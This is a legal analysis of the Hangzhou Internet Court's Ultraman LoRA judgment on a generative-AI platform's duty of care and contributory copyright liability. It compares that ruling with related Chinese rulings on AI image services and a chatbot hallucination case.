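# The Hangzhou Ultraman LoRA case and the duty of care of generative-AI platforms

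## The platform, the Ultraman models and the law on users' infringement

On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, held a technology company liable for helping users of its AI image service to infringe copyright in Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science-fiction franchise. The court found that the company should have known what its users were doing and had not taken reasonable measures against it. It ordered the company to stop and pay RMB 30,000 (about US$4,200).

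The service was a generative-AI platform, on which users could generate content with AI models and also train and share models. Chinese courts had long dealt with sites whose users upload other people's work, but a platform that helps users make the infringing picture is a newer problem. Song and Wang, of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, call this the first Chinese case in which a court found such a platform liable for contributory infringement, which means helping another person infringe while knowing, or having reason to know, of the infringement. Chinese law calls this aiding infringement. An appeal court upheld the judgment in December 2024.

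### The parties and the platform

Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development filed the case against Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology on 20 February 2024, according to the law firm CMS. Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025) translates the Chinese name of Shuimu's service literally as Tentacle AI.

Xinchuanghua is the exclusive licensee of Ultraman's owner, Tsuburaya Productions of Japan, according to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, which describes another Xinchuanghua suit. The licence includes the right to enforce the copyright in China (Tse 2024, *Generative artificial intelligence services infringed rights of reproduction and adaptation*). When the court announced the case on 10 February 2025, it named neither party, and some early reports wrongly identified Tsuburaya as the plaintiff. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* presumed that Tsuburaya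 had sued. Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Internet Court issued a ruling finding artificial intelligence platform liable* states this as fact, and also mistakes the date of the announcement for the date of the ruling.

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe how the acts of different people led to the Ultraman pictures. A user chose the platform's model-creation function, uploaded pictures of Ultraman, picked a base model (a general image model) and adjusted the training parameters. The training produced a LoRA model, a small add-on file that makes a base model reliably produce a particular character or style. Its cover and sample pictures were substantially similar to Ultraman. The user could then publish the model or share a link to it. Anyone else on the platform could then enter a prompt about Ultraman, apply the published add-on to a base model and generate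 a new picture of the character, which they could publish or download.

Users supplied the pictures and made the decisions to train and publish, while Shuimu supplied the base models and the tools. China IP Law Update reports that Shuimu's site also displayed Ultraman pictures and Ultraman LoRA models on its homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", where visitors could apply, download or share them. In Chinese commercial usage, an "IP" is an owned franchise or character, so the second heading makes it harder for Shuimu to plead ignorance.

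### How a LoRA model works

LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models, because retraining all 175 billion parameters of the model GPT-3 for each new task was prohibitively expensive. A neural network does much of its work by multiplying its inputs by large tables of numbers, the weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

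$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$, the rank, is small. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W$ and can be added to it, but only the two smaller matrices need to be trained and stored. This rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task has a much simpler structure than the model itself, so a low-rank correction can express it. In the original method, $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

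*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values in a LoRA add-on for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the add-on has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, a language model, adapting only some of the matrices and using a rank of 4. This shrank the file to save after training from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred adapted versions would together take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Switching tasks means subtracting one correction and adding another. The method works on any layer of this type, and people use it on image models in the same way.

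One base model can serve any number of characters, each with its own LoRA file that takes little computing power to train and is easy to share. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing public supply of these modules on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. The Ultraman file contained corrections to a base model's weights, not pictures of Ultraman, and could not generate images without a base model. Combined with one, it reproduced the character's features consistently, where results would otherwise vary at random. The court gave that consistency much weight in setting the platform's duty of care, the level of attention and prevention the law expects of it.

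### The claims and the defence

Xinchuanghua alleged that Shuimu had infringed its right of communication through information networks, the copyright owner's exclusive right to make a work available online on demand, by putting the pictures and models online. It also alleged that training the Ultraman model and generating images with it amounted to unfair competition. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that it supported this second claim by pointing to 18 images and models that bore some resemblance to Ultraman. Xinchuanghua asked for RMB 300,000 to cover losses and legal costs. According to CMS, it also sought an end to the training and publishing of related models, the deletion of all related models, images, materials and data, and a block on the character and its keywords across the platform.

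The plaintiff won a tenth of the money it claimed and only some of the other orders it sought. As Ma and colleagues summarise the order, Shuimu had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models, stop offering those models and take effective steps against further infringement. The court refused to order the removal of every trace of Ultraman because, according to Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices, users might still lawfully use the character for study, research or private enjoyment. It also rejected the unfair-competition claim because copyright law already covered the conduct.

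Shuimu argued that it supplied a tool. It said that it had fitted third parties' open-source model code to its platform and provided no training data, and that users had supplied every picture of Ultraman. According to CMS, it added that its user agreement covered intellectual property, that it had a procedure for taking down infringing content on notice, and that its training service had many lawful uses. It therefore claimed the safe harbour, which shields a platform from damages for users' infringement if the platform neither knew nor should have known of the infringement and acts promptly on notice.

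Much of this is a good answer to a claim of direct infringement, which requires the defendant itself to do something the law reserves to the copyright owner. The court found no direct infringement. It is a weaker answer to a claim of aiding infringement, because a helper leaves the infringing act to somebody else. That claim depended on what Shuimu should have known and what it did about it.

### When an operator answers for its users

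Article 2 of the State Council's *信息网络传播权保护条例* (2006), the regulation protecting the right of communication through information networks, requires anyone who offers another person's work to the public over a network to get permission and pay. Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's *关于审理侵害信息网络传播权民事纠纷案件适用法律若干问题的规定* (2012, amended 2020), its provisions for civil disputes over that right, defines offering a work as uploading it to a server, sharing a file or the like, so that the public can obtain it at a time and place of their own choosing. A user who published an Ultraman picture on Tentacle AI plainly did this. This is less obvious for a LoRA file, which holds no picture, but the published models came with covers and samples that did show the character.

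An operator can also be a direct infringer. Article 4 covers operators who provide works jointly with others, for instance by dividing the labour, and exempts those who can prove they offered only a technical service such as storage, search, linking or file sharing. The liability of operators who are not direct infringers depends on fault, and the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020) sets out the basic rules.

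Under article 1194 of the code, users and network service providers are each liable for their own infringements. Articles 1195 and 1196 set out the notice procedure. A right holder may send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity, and the provider must promptly forward it to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting or blocking the material. A provider that is too slow shares liability with the user, but only for the additional harm the delay caused. The user may reply with a declaration of non-infringement, which the provider forwards to the right holder. If the provider does not learn of a complaint or lawsuit within a reasonable time after that, it must lift the measures.

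Under Article 1197, a provider that knows or should have known of a user's infringement and fails to take necessary measures is jointly and severally liable with the user, even if it received no notice. Here the code does not limit liability to the additional harm. A company that processes every notice it receives can therefore still be liable if the signs of infringement were plain enough without one. Shuimu was liable on this basis.

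What counts as a plain enough sign is mostly a matter for the 2012 Provisions. Article 7 distinguishes aiding from abetting, where a provider induces users to infringe by words, offers of technical support or reward points. (Shuimu did reward users for publishing models, as Hogan Lovells mentions, but the court found aiding only.) Article 8 then protects providers in two ways. A court may not find fault merely because a provider did not review users' conduct on its own initiative, and it must find no fault where the provider proves that it took reasonable and effective technical measures and still could hardly have discovered the infringement. There is thus no general duty to review. For the finding that a provider should have known, article 9 tells courts to ask whether the specific infringement was obvious, and to weigh:

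- the ability to manage information that the provider ought to have, given the nature of its service, how it operates and how likely it is to give rise to infringement;
- the type and fame of the works, and how conspicuous the infringing material was;
- whether the provider itself selected, edited, modified or recommended the works;
- whether it actively took reasonable measures to prevent infringement;
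- whether it set up a convenient way to receive notices and responded to them reasonably and in time;
- whether it took reasonable measures against repeated infringement by the same user;
- any other relevant factor.

Articles 8 and 9 are somewhat in tension. Under Article 8, a platform is not at fault for failing to review content, but Article 9 counts a failure to take preventive measures towards fault, and reviewing content is one of the more obvious preventive measures. The Provisions let the judge decide how much prevention a given service owes, and two further rules increase that amount.

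One concerns display. Under article 12, a court may find that the provider of a storage service should have known of an infringement if it placed popular films, television works or the like on its homepage or another main page where it would clearly notice them, or if it selected, arranged or recommended them. Article 10 has a similar rule for rankings, catalogues and summaries that recommend such works. The other, article 11, concerns money. A provider that profits directly from the works its users supply bears a higher duty of care. Advertising tied to a particular work counts as direct profit, while general advertising and service fees do not. This exclusion matters to the case because Shuimu earned its income from memberships and points, which at first sight look like general service fees.

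The Hangzhou courts had already read the rule on profit broadly. In 2022 they heard a dispute over Bigverse, a marketplace for NFTs (tokens that record ownership of a digital item), where a user had sold a picture called "Fat Tiger Vaccine" for 899 yuan with a microblog watermark still on it. According to WIPO's *Yuanyuzhou Company v Qice Company* (2023), the Internet Court held that the operator profited directly from the works on sale and had the means to control and check them, so it owed a higher duty of care. The operator objected on appeal that it charged no fee for creating the tokens, but the appeal court upheld the award of 4,000 yuan. It added that such an operator should check where a work comes from when a user turns it into a token. Such a check is close to the prior review that article 8 does not generally require.

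### Service provider or content producer

All these rules presuppose a "network service provider", and it was not certain that a generative-AI platform is one. The legal scholar Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, an article on the copyright liability of such platforms, explains that China took its safe harbour from American law, together with a list of four services: transmission, temporary storage, hosting, and search or linking. Generating new content is not on the list. Xiong would still apply the hosting and search rules by analogy, arguing that such a platform responds to users' prompts and neither stores the infringing picture beforehand nor decides what will be in it. This description fits a plain text-to-image service better than Tentacle AI, where published models and pictures were kept on the site for others to find. The hosting rules can apply to that part of Shuimu's business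 almost without analogy.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services made the classification harder. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023, half a year before Xinchuanghua sued. They apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 22, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports, defines a "generative AI service provider" as an organisation or individual that uses the technology to provide generative-AI services. Yet article 9 makes the same provider responsible as "a producer of online information content". The draft of April 2023, which AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* gives in English, was even blunter and made providers responsible as producers of the generated content itself.

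Under copyright law, if Shuimu produced the Ultraman pictures, it looks like a direct infringer regardless of what it should have known, but if it only provided a service, a court has to establish fault. Xiong traces the term "producer" to a 2020 regulation on online content, where it covers anyone who makes, copies or publishes information, and objects to using it in copyright law. The Measures are based on the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, which the state uses to supervise companies, and in his view they cannot directly settle who owes damages to whom. The Hangzhou court's method was consistent with this. Xiong notes that the court called the platform a new type of network service but judged it under the existing distinction between providing content and providing a service, so it had to decide how much care Shuimu owed.

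## How the court set the platform's duty of care

The court first asked who had made Ultraman available to the public. In its announcement, translated by China IP Law Update, it gave two reasons for finding that Shuimu had not. There was no evidence that the company and its users had jointly provided the infringing works, and the company had not itself done anything that the right of communication through information networks reserves to the owner. The first reason means that article 4 of the 2012 Provisions, which covers providers who divide the labour with others, does not apply. Ma and colleagues explain that the article does not cover a platform of this kind because the platform supplies no infringing data, cannot control how a picture is generated and has no intention of collaborating with the user.

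The second reason depends on which right Xinchuanghua invoked. Xiong distinguishes generating a picture from spreading it. The platform delivers the picture only to the user who asked for it, and it is the user who makes it available to the public by publishing it. A claim about copying or adapting the character would have put the generation itself in dispute, and Shuimu, whose service generated the pictures, would have found it harder to argue that the disputed act was its users'.

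The court also held that Shuimu did not necessarily have a duty to review training pictures, or the spread of the results, beforehand, because users supplied the pictures and decided whether to generate and publish. The words "not necessarily" rule out an automatic duty for all platforms but leave room for a court to expect a platform to check particular material. The policy reason, according to Ma and colleagues, is that screening every input would overburden platforms and hold back the industry. Shuimu was therefore liable only if it was at fault over the specific infringement.

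In its announcement, the court considered four sets of factors in assessing fault: the nature of the service and its profit model, the fame of the work and the obviousness of the infringement, the possible consequences of generative AI, and the measures taken against infringement. It considered them together and gave none a fixed weight. Hogan Lovells treats profit as a separate factor, which is a better reading of the judgment because the profit model supports the court's conclusion much less than the other factors do.

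### A service adapted for end users

The court contrasted Shuimu with the developers of the open-source models it used, who supply a general algorithm. Shuimu had modified and improved the models for particular uses, offered the public a service that directly met their needs, and earned money from the generated content. Considering the type of service, its business logic and the cost of prevention, the court concluded that Shuimu should keep a sufficient understanding of the content in its field of use.

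The court was applying the first factor in article 9, a provider's ability to manage information given the nature of its service, to an industry with several layers. The company that runs the website can see and remove the published models, while the developer of a base model cannot see what others later train on top of it. This is a convincing reason to put the duty on Shuimu rather than the developer, but it is little help in deciding how heavy the duty should be. Most companies that build a consumer service on an open-source model adapt it for their customers, and doing so is not a sign that any customer will copy Ultraman.

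The duty of care could instead depend on what the platform does with users' uploads. In *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？* (时, 2026), a Workers' Daily article on copyright and training data, the Beijing lawyer Wang Hua regards a platform as close to a neutral service if it uses an upload only to answer the request at hand and neither stores it nor trains on it. A platform that uses uploads to train or improve a model is, in Wang's view, itself using the content and should take more care over where it came from. Shuimu falls between these two cases because its service trained models on the uploaded pictures, but users started the training and decided what to do with the resulting add-ons.

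### Membership fees, points and rewards

The court concluded that Shuimu profited directly from the creative services on its platform, based on its sales of memberships and points and its rewards to users. According to Hogan Lovells, users earned rewards for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends.

The court's finding on profit is probably the weakest step in the judgment. Article 11 of the 2012 Provisions concerns direct profit from users' works and excludes general service fees, while the court found a profit from creative services, a broader idea. A membership fee is not a payment for Ultraman, since a member who made only landscapes would have been just as profitable. Points would be a closer link if users spent them on individual pictures or training runs, but Shuimu would still have earned the same from a lawful picture as from an infringing one.

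The rewards are better evidence for a higher duty of care. A company that rewards people for publishing models actively encourages uploads, and a famous character is an easy choice for a user who wants the reward. This concerns risk, so it belongs under article 9, where courts consider how a service operates and how likely it is to give rise to infringement. The rewards would have supported a higher duty there without any finding of direct profit.

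### A famous character in plain view

The court found that Ultraman was well known and that the pictures on the homepage and on the models' covers or samples made the infringement relatively obvious. Articles 9 and 12 already cover fame and prominent display, so the court needed no new law.

Of all the evidence, the display of Ultraman pictures on Shuimu's site comes closest to showing that Shuimu should have known of these particular infringements, and not only that some users infringe. The character's fame matters partly because staff would recognise him without special knowledge. Seeing Ultraman on the site would not by itself give Shuimu reason to think the pictures were unauthorised, but his fame also makes it unlikely that an ordinary user who uploads them has a licence to publish them.

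How the pictures reached the homepage is less clear. Hogan Lovells writes that the platform actively featured them, while the court says in its announcement only that they were there. If an algorithm had chosen them, Shuimu could have argued that it had not recommended them. Xiong cites a Beijing judgment where the court held a platform to a higher duty of care but still declined to treat algorithmic recommendation as active editing or recommending. I doubt that this argument would have worked for Shuimu. Somebody at the company decided to have a category called "IP Works", and it is reasonable to expect a company to look at its own homepage, even if an algorithm fills it.

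### Stable output

The court accepted much of Shuimu's position on ordinary image generation, agreeing that a provider generally cannot identify what users will produce or intervene in it. But it reasoned that the stable output of the Ultraman LoRA model made identification and intervention easier. Other users could also apply the published models repeatedly, so the infringement was clearly likely to spread, and Shuimu should have foreseen it.

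The argument about intervention is strong. A published LoRA model is a single file with a cover picture, and deleting it removes the source of many infringing pictures at once. Where there is no LoRA model, a platform has to catch infringing pictures one at a time. Xiong points out that users can get round blocked words by rephrasing, and that the filters on video sites, which match an upload against a copy of the original, do not work well on newly generated pictures that differ from it.

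Xiong would require a platform to alter its model only where evidence shows that a particular prompt repeatedly produces infringing content, because engineers cannot yet explain why a large model sometimes reproduces a work. That difficulty hardly arises with a LoRA model, since the platform can withdraw the add-on without changing the base model. Filtering is also more promising for LoRA models, because the pictures that users upload for training are often existing images of the character, which a filter could match if the right holder had supplied reference copies. The court did not require such filtering.

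However, the stability of a LoRA model's output is limited evidence of the platform's fault. A LoRA model reproduces a user's own character, or a licensed one, just as faithfully, so offering LoRA training is not in itself suspicious. No one can tell what images a file of weights will produce without running it or seeing samples. Shuimu could foresee that this model would produce Ultraman because the cover showed Ultraman, so the argument from stable output depends on the evidence of what was displayed.

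This is also the part of the judgment most specific to generative AI. The idea that a platform owes more care because one kind of model makes its output predictable is new. When the Supreme People's Court drew up its list of factors in 2012, it had in mind services that store or find existing works. Xiong is right, though, that the Hangzhou court kept to the existing legal test, and article 9 already covers the likelihood of infringement.

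### Measures before and after the lawsuit

Shuimu's user agreement said that the company would not review what users uploaded and published. According to Hogan Lovells, the evidence did not clearly show that the site had a reasonably prominent complaint channel. After learning of the lawsuit, Shuimu blocked some of the content and began reviewing material in the background for intellectual-property problems. The court concluded that the company could have taken measures in keeping with the technology of the time but failed to do so.

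The clause in the user agreement proves little by itself, because a platform with no general duty to review content can hardly be at fault for telling its users so. It counted against Shuimu because of the homepage, since a company that has chosen not to review content cannot easily claim that it did not know what was on its own homepage.

The complaint channel matters more. CMS reports that Shuimu said it had a notice-and-takedown procedure. But if right holders cannot find it, a lack of complaints does not show a lack of infringement, and a safe harbour that depends on prompt action after notice does little to protect them. Article 9 expressly mentions a convenient way to receive notices, so the court's position was well supported.

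The court's use of the later measures needs more caution. Shuimu introduced the blocking and the review in the roughly seven months between the suit and the judgment, so they probably did not depend on technology that did not exist shortly before the suit. To that extent the inference is sound and rebuts any claim that prevention was impossible.

But Shuimu also learned from the lawsuit which character to look for and who objected. Blocking Ultraman after a complaint is far easier than finding every protected character on the site without help. The later measures therefore show that Shuimu could have blocked the material, but not that it could have detected it. In this case, the homepage display is evidence that Shuimu could have detected Ultraman, but there would be no such evidence for a less visible character.

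If a court treats improvements as proof of earlier neglect, it also gives a platform facing a lawsuit a reason to delay them. The platform would still have to delete the disputed material, because delay after notice creates separate liability under article 1195 of the Civil Code. But it might put off wider reforms, such as background review, that would help right holders who have not sued. A court can reduce this risk by using later measures only to show feasibility and relying on earlier facts to show fault. The Hangzhou court had enough earlier facts to do this. On appeal, the higher court viewed the same measures more favorably, though in connection with the unfair-competition claim.

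### How the factors work together

A hypothetical case shows how much depended on the facts. Suppose a user of the same platform trains a LoRA model on the heroine of an obscure web comic. The model never appears on the homepage or in a featured category, and a button beside it lets anyone report it to staff who handle complaints promptly.

Suppose a user had instead uploaded a LoRA model of the heroine of a little-known comic, and it drew her as reliably as the other model drew Ultraman. Even if the platform's service, fees and rewards were the same, a court would struggle to find it at fault before a complaint, because nobody at the company would have had any reason to recognise her. The business model and the stable output may raise the level of care the platform owes, but the platform would not learn of this infringement from them. Once the comic's author complains, the stable output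 counts heavily against a platform that delays, because it then knows of the infringement and could stop much of it by deleting one file.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a platform may meet its duty by showing either that the infringement was hard to identify or that it made efforts to prevent it. The guarantee in article 8 is narrower because it requires both effective technical measures and an infringement that was hard to discover. A complaint button may not be an effective enough technical measure. The platform in the example would more likely win because the signs of infringement considered under article 9 were missing. Some of these features were present in the later Medusa case in Shanghai, which the platform won.

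### The orders and the remark on training

The RMB 30,000 covered Xinchuanghua's losses and reasonable costs. Hogan Lovells notes that the court did not say how responsibility should be divided among the platform, the model developers and the users. The court did not need to, because Xinchuanghua had sued only the platform.

According to *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (蔡 and 邱, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that train models, the court described the LoRA models that Shuimu had to delete as containing features that reflected Ultraman's original design. The court thus accepted that a file of weights can embody a character's protected features even though it contains no picture.

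The court refused to order the wider deletion because users might still use the character lawfully, but this reason applied only to pictures they kept on the platform and did not share. The court added that the right holder or its licensees might be using such pictures themselves. Publication therefore mattered to the remedy as well as to liability. The court ordered Shuimu to remove the pictures users had published, but did not require it to delete those they stored privately.

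In the same passage, 蔡 and 邱 report, the court remarked that training may in principle be fair use. The court reasoned that the usual purpose of training is to learn from earlier works to create new ones, and that training keeps the earlier works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. It made an exception where the evidence shows that the purpose is to use a work's original expression, or that the training has affected the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. A LoRA model trained specifically to reproduce Ultraman seems to fall within that exception, so the remark fits the training of general models better than the training of this one.

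## Three other rulings on generative-AI services

Chinese courts have reached different results on similar services. Seven months before the Hangzhou judgment, a court in Guangzhou held that the operator of a simpler image service had directly infringed the copyright in Ultraman. Two Shanghai courts later cleared a platform whose user had trained and published LoRA models much as Shuimu's users did. Between the two Shanghai rulings, the Hangzhou Internet Court applied a duty of care in a case about a chatbot that gave false information.

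### Guangzhou: Ultraman on request

Xinchuanghua also brought the Guangzhou case, under its English name, Shanghai Character License Administrative. In late December 2023, the company found that a website, which the court called Tab, could generate images of Ultraman. Tab offered AI chat and AI drawing. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), it used another company's model through a programming interface. Users could get an image by entering a prompt such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna", without uploading pictures or training an add-on.

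The court gave judgment on 8 February 2024, a month and three days after the filing. According to KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the court presumed that the operator had access to Ultraman because the series is famous and runs on Chinese streaming sites. The prompt "Ultraman" had produced a picture identical to an existing one, which the court found infringed the reproduction right. It found that some pictures infringed the adaptation right because they kept part of the original design and added new features. The court did not rule on the right of communication through information networks, the only right at issue in Hangzhou, because that claim concerned the same act.

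The translators of the Guangzhou Internet Court's 2024 judgment describe it as possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative-AI service directly liable. The operator had argued that the Interim Measures did not apply to it because the model was not its own. The court answered that article 22's definition of a provider includes companies that offer the service through a programming interface. As 蔡 and 邱 read the judgment, the court thought the operator had strong control over the output and an independent duty to manage it.

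That view is hard to reconcile with the Hangzhou court's acceptance that a provider generally cannot identify what users will produce or intervene in it. Tab's operator probably had less control than Shuimu, since it merely called someone else's model. It could still decide which prompts to accept and which pictures to show, and the court in its case directed its order at those decisions. The operator had already blocked some keywords, but at trial other words connected with Ultraman still produced the character. The court ordered it to take further technical measures, such as keyword filtering, until prompts about Ultraman no longer led to substantially similar pictures. The order is demanding because the operator must achieve that result even though users can keep rephrasing their prompts.

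The court refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. Xinchuanghua had not sued the model's supplier, so the court did not decide whether the supplier was liable.

The duty of care came in only when the court turned to damages. It found three failings under the Interim Measures:

- The site had no complaint mechanism by the date of the trial.
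- The operator had not warned users, in its terms or elsewhere, against infringing other people's rights.
- It had not clearly labelled the pictures as AI-generated.

The missing complaint mechanism is the most relevant of these, since it left the owner without an easy way to stop the pictures. The missing label has much less to do with the harm, because a picture of Ultraman is still a copy with a label on it. The court reasoned, however, that labels protect copyright owners as well as the public's right to information.

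Xinchuanghua asked for RMB 300,000 and received RMB 10,000 (about US$1,400), including its costs. Bird & Bird report that the court considered Ultraman's fame, the operator's efforts to limit further infringement and the small reach of the pictures. The court also warned against placing excessive obligations on providers. But even a careful operator in Tab's position would have infringed and had to stop, whereas a careful platform in the Hangzhou case would not have been liable.

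Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe a consensus among the courts of three regions that platforms are not direct infringers. Their wording limits the consensus to cases where users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results, which excludes Tab. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, state a similar rule, with exceptions for platforms that supply infringing training data, directly control generation or collude with users. Only the exception for direct control could cover Tab, and the argument for applying it is weak.

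### Shanghai: the Medusa models

Medusa is a character in *Battle Through the Heavens*, a Chinese web novel that became an animated series in 2017. A user surnamed Li took more than twenty images of her from the series, used an AI image platform's "Train LoRA" function to make two models, and published and sold them. Other users could then generate pictures identical or substantially similar to the character. The copyright owner sued both Li and the platform's operator. The owner accused the operator of hosting and recommending infringing models, including several based on characters from the same series, according to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, an entry in Hogan Lovells' case tracker.

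On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held Li liable for infringing the reproduction right and the right of communication through information networks, but cleared the operator. It ordered Li to pay RMB 50,000 (about US$7,350). A newspaper report collected in OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* divides this into RMB 30,000 for losses and RMB 20,000 for enforcement costs. Rouse's *News & Cases from China* (2026) reports that the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court dismissed appeals by both Li and the owner on 29 April 2026.

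The appeal court reasoned that the operator had supplied a technical service and had not copied or spread the character itself. According to 蔡 and 邱, the court held that the infringement was not obvious to someone paying ordinary attention, because deciding whether Li's output was substantially similar to Medusa took considerable judgement. The platform had a reporting function on its model pages and reviewed models before release, blocking plainly unlawful content. After notice, it promptly deleted or blocked the material and disconnected links. Rouse adds that the court thought the service had substantial non-infringing uses and that the operator could not have foreseen or avoided what Li did.

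The reasoning on obviousness depends on who is looking. Anyone who knew the series could have recognised Medusa in the pictures at once. 赵 and 阮 (2026), both at a Shanghai law university, discuss the appeal in *如何认定AI模型生成平台的著作权侵权责任* and argue that only particular animation fans know her. They add that "Medusa" can also mean a figure in Greek myth, a song or a plant. Their point about the name is good, because blocking the word would also block much lawful material. Their point about fame is weaker. The report in the OECD collection describes the novel as the first on its site to pass 100 million clicks, and the animation led Tencent Video's ranking of paid shows in the first half of 2025. Her fans are a very large group, though a moderator might still not recognise her.

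The review before release also deserves some scepticism. The platform's automated check approved Li's models. The court was entitled to count the check in the operator's favour, since a duty to take reasonable steps does not require those steps to succeed. But a check for plainly unlawful content may do little for copyright owners, and giving platforms credit merely for having a check encourages them to install one without asking whether it works.

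#### Copying and adapting

The appeal court also clarified when training infringes the reproduction right. It described this right as in essence a "right of re-presentation", meaning that a copy must allow someone to perceive the work, directly or indirectly. The court explained that a LoRA model retains a low-rank statistical compression of the pictures it is trained on, not an encoding of the originals, and will not necessarily reproduce them. Feeding the Medusa pictures into the model therefore infringed the right only once the model, on a user's instruction, produced something substantially similar to them. This narrowed the first ruling, in which, according to HLC, the Jinshan court had found that Li reproduced the character while extracting the source pictures and throughout the training, publication and use of the model.

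The Jinshan court disagreed with the Guangzhou court about adaptation. It held that pictures made by AI without substantial human intellectual input are not works, so Li had not adapted Medusa into a new work. The Guangzhou court had found that AI pictures with new features were infringing adaptations, and had not required a human author. The disagreement made little difference to the amount awarded in either case, because both courts found infringement of the reproduction right. It would matter more where an AI picture borrows from a character but differs too much from it to be a copy.

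#### Later Shanghai material

The Jinshan court discussed the case again on 13 November 2026, when it released a white paper on services to businesses. The paper covers 9,086 cases that the court accepted between January 2023 and September 2026, most of which presumably have nothing to do with AI. A news report on the release, *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (朱 and 唐, 2026), mentions no generative-AI case after Medusa.

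At the same event, Judge Tang Ruoyu said that the safe harbour applies to AI platforms and that a platform that promptly removes infringing content after notice need not pay damages. This is incomplete as a general rule. Shuimu lost because it should have known about the infringement without any notice.

Another Shanghai case, which the Supreme People's Court publicised in September 2026, involved an AI search engine. When a rights holder searched for two of its television series, the top results were links to copies on a third party's file-storage service. According to *AI搜索引擎搜出盗版视频，平台是否担责？* (2026), in the *Qilu Evening News*, the court found that the search engine's operator had not aided infringement. It reasoned that the results came from public web pages, that existing technology could not automatically recognise the infringement, and that the company had registered its algorithm and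 acted promptly once it knew. The reasoning resembles that in Medusa, though a search engine that links to other sites has less control over the material than a platform that stores models.

### Hangzhou: the chatbot's promise

The Hangzhou Internet Court's "hallucination" case concerned a chatbot's factual error, not copyright. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it repeated the claim and generated a promise of RMB 100,000 in compensation if it was wrong. After he supplied the university's own admissions information, the chatbot said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for RMB 9,999.

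Sources disagree on when the court ruled. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025 and cites a post of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had already taken effect. The December date must be right, and the January one may come from later press coverage.

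The promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot declare an intention of its own, and the company had neither used the chatbot to make such an offer nor indicated that it would stand behind its output. The court then applied ordinary liability for fault rather than the strict liability that applies to defective products. 宋 and 吴 (2026) report in *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* that the court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose or workable quality standard, its output is not usually highly dangerous, and the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer. The court also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry.

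It named three duties of care:

- **Prohibited content.** The provider must strictly review toxic, harmful or illegal information that the law forbids.
- **Warnings.** It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with express warnings at the right moment where important interests, such as personal safety or property, are at stake.
- **Reliability.** It must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate. The court expected more of services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

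The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material before composing an answer. The court held that these measures met the company's duty of care. The user also had no evidence of a loss, and the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

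Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comments appear alongside 宋 and 吴's report, interprets the duty on prohibited content as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault whenever its system generates such content. For accuracy, in Cheng's view, the provider need only make reasonable efforts. Copyright is hard to place in this scheme. Infringing pictures are unlawful, but if they all counted as prohibited content, a platform would be at fault for each one, and the same court had rejected that approach in the Ultraman case. The strict duty makes more sense if it covers only material whose generation the law bans outright.

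A chatbot's user, who might be harmed by a wrong answer, can read a warning and check the answer elsewhere. But a notice telling users not to infringe protects a copyright owner only if users obey it. The chatbot ruling therefore gives an image platform little reason to think that a prominent notice will be enough.

### Why Shuimu lost and the Shanghai platform won

| Case | Service | Legal route | Measures in place | Result |
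|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, Ultraman (February 2024) | Image site using a third party's model | Direct infringement of reproduction and adaptation rights | Some keyword filters; no complaint mechanism, user warning or clear labels | Operator liable for RMB 10,000 and must prevent further infringing output |
| Hangzhou, Ultraman (September 2024; upheld December 2024) | Image platform with LoRA training and sharing | Aiding infringement of the communication right | No clearly prominent complaint channel; blocking and review after the lawsuit | Platform liable for RMB 30,000 and must delete published pictures and models |
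| Shanghai, Medusa (November 2025; upheld April 2026) | Image platform with LoRA training and sharing | User's direct infringement; platform's fault | Reporting function, review before release, prompt removal | User liable for RMB 50,000; platform not liable |
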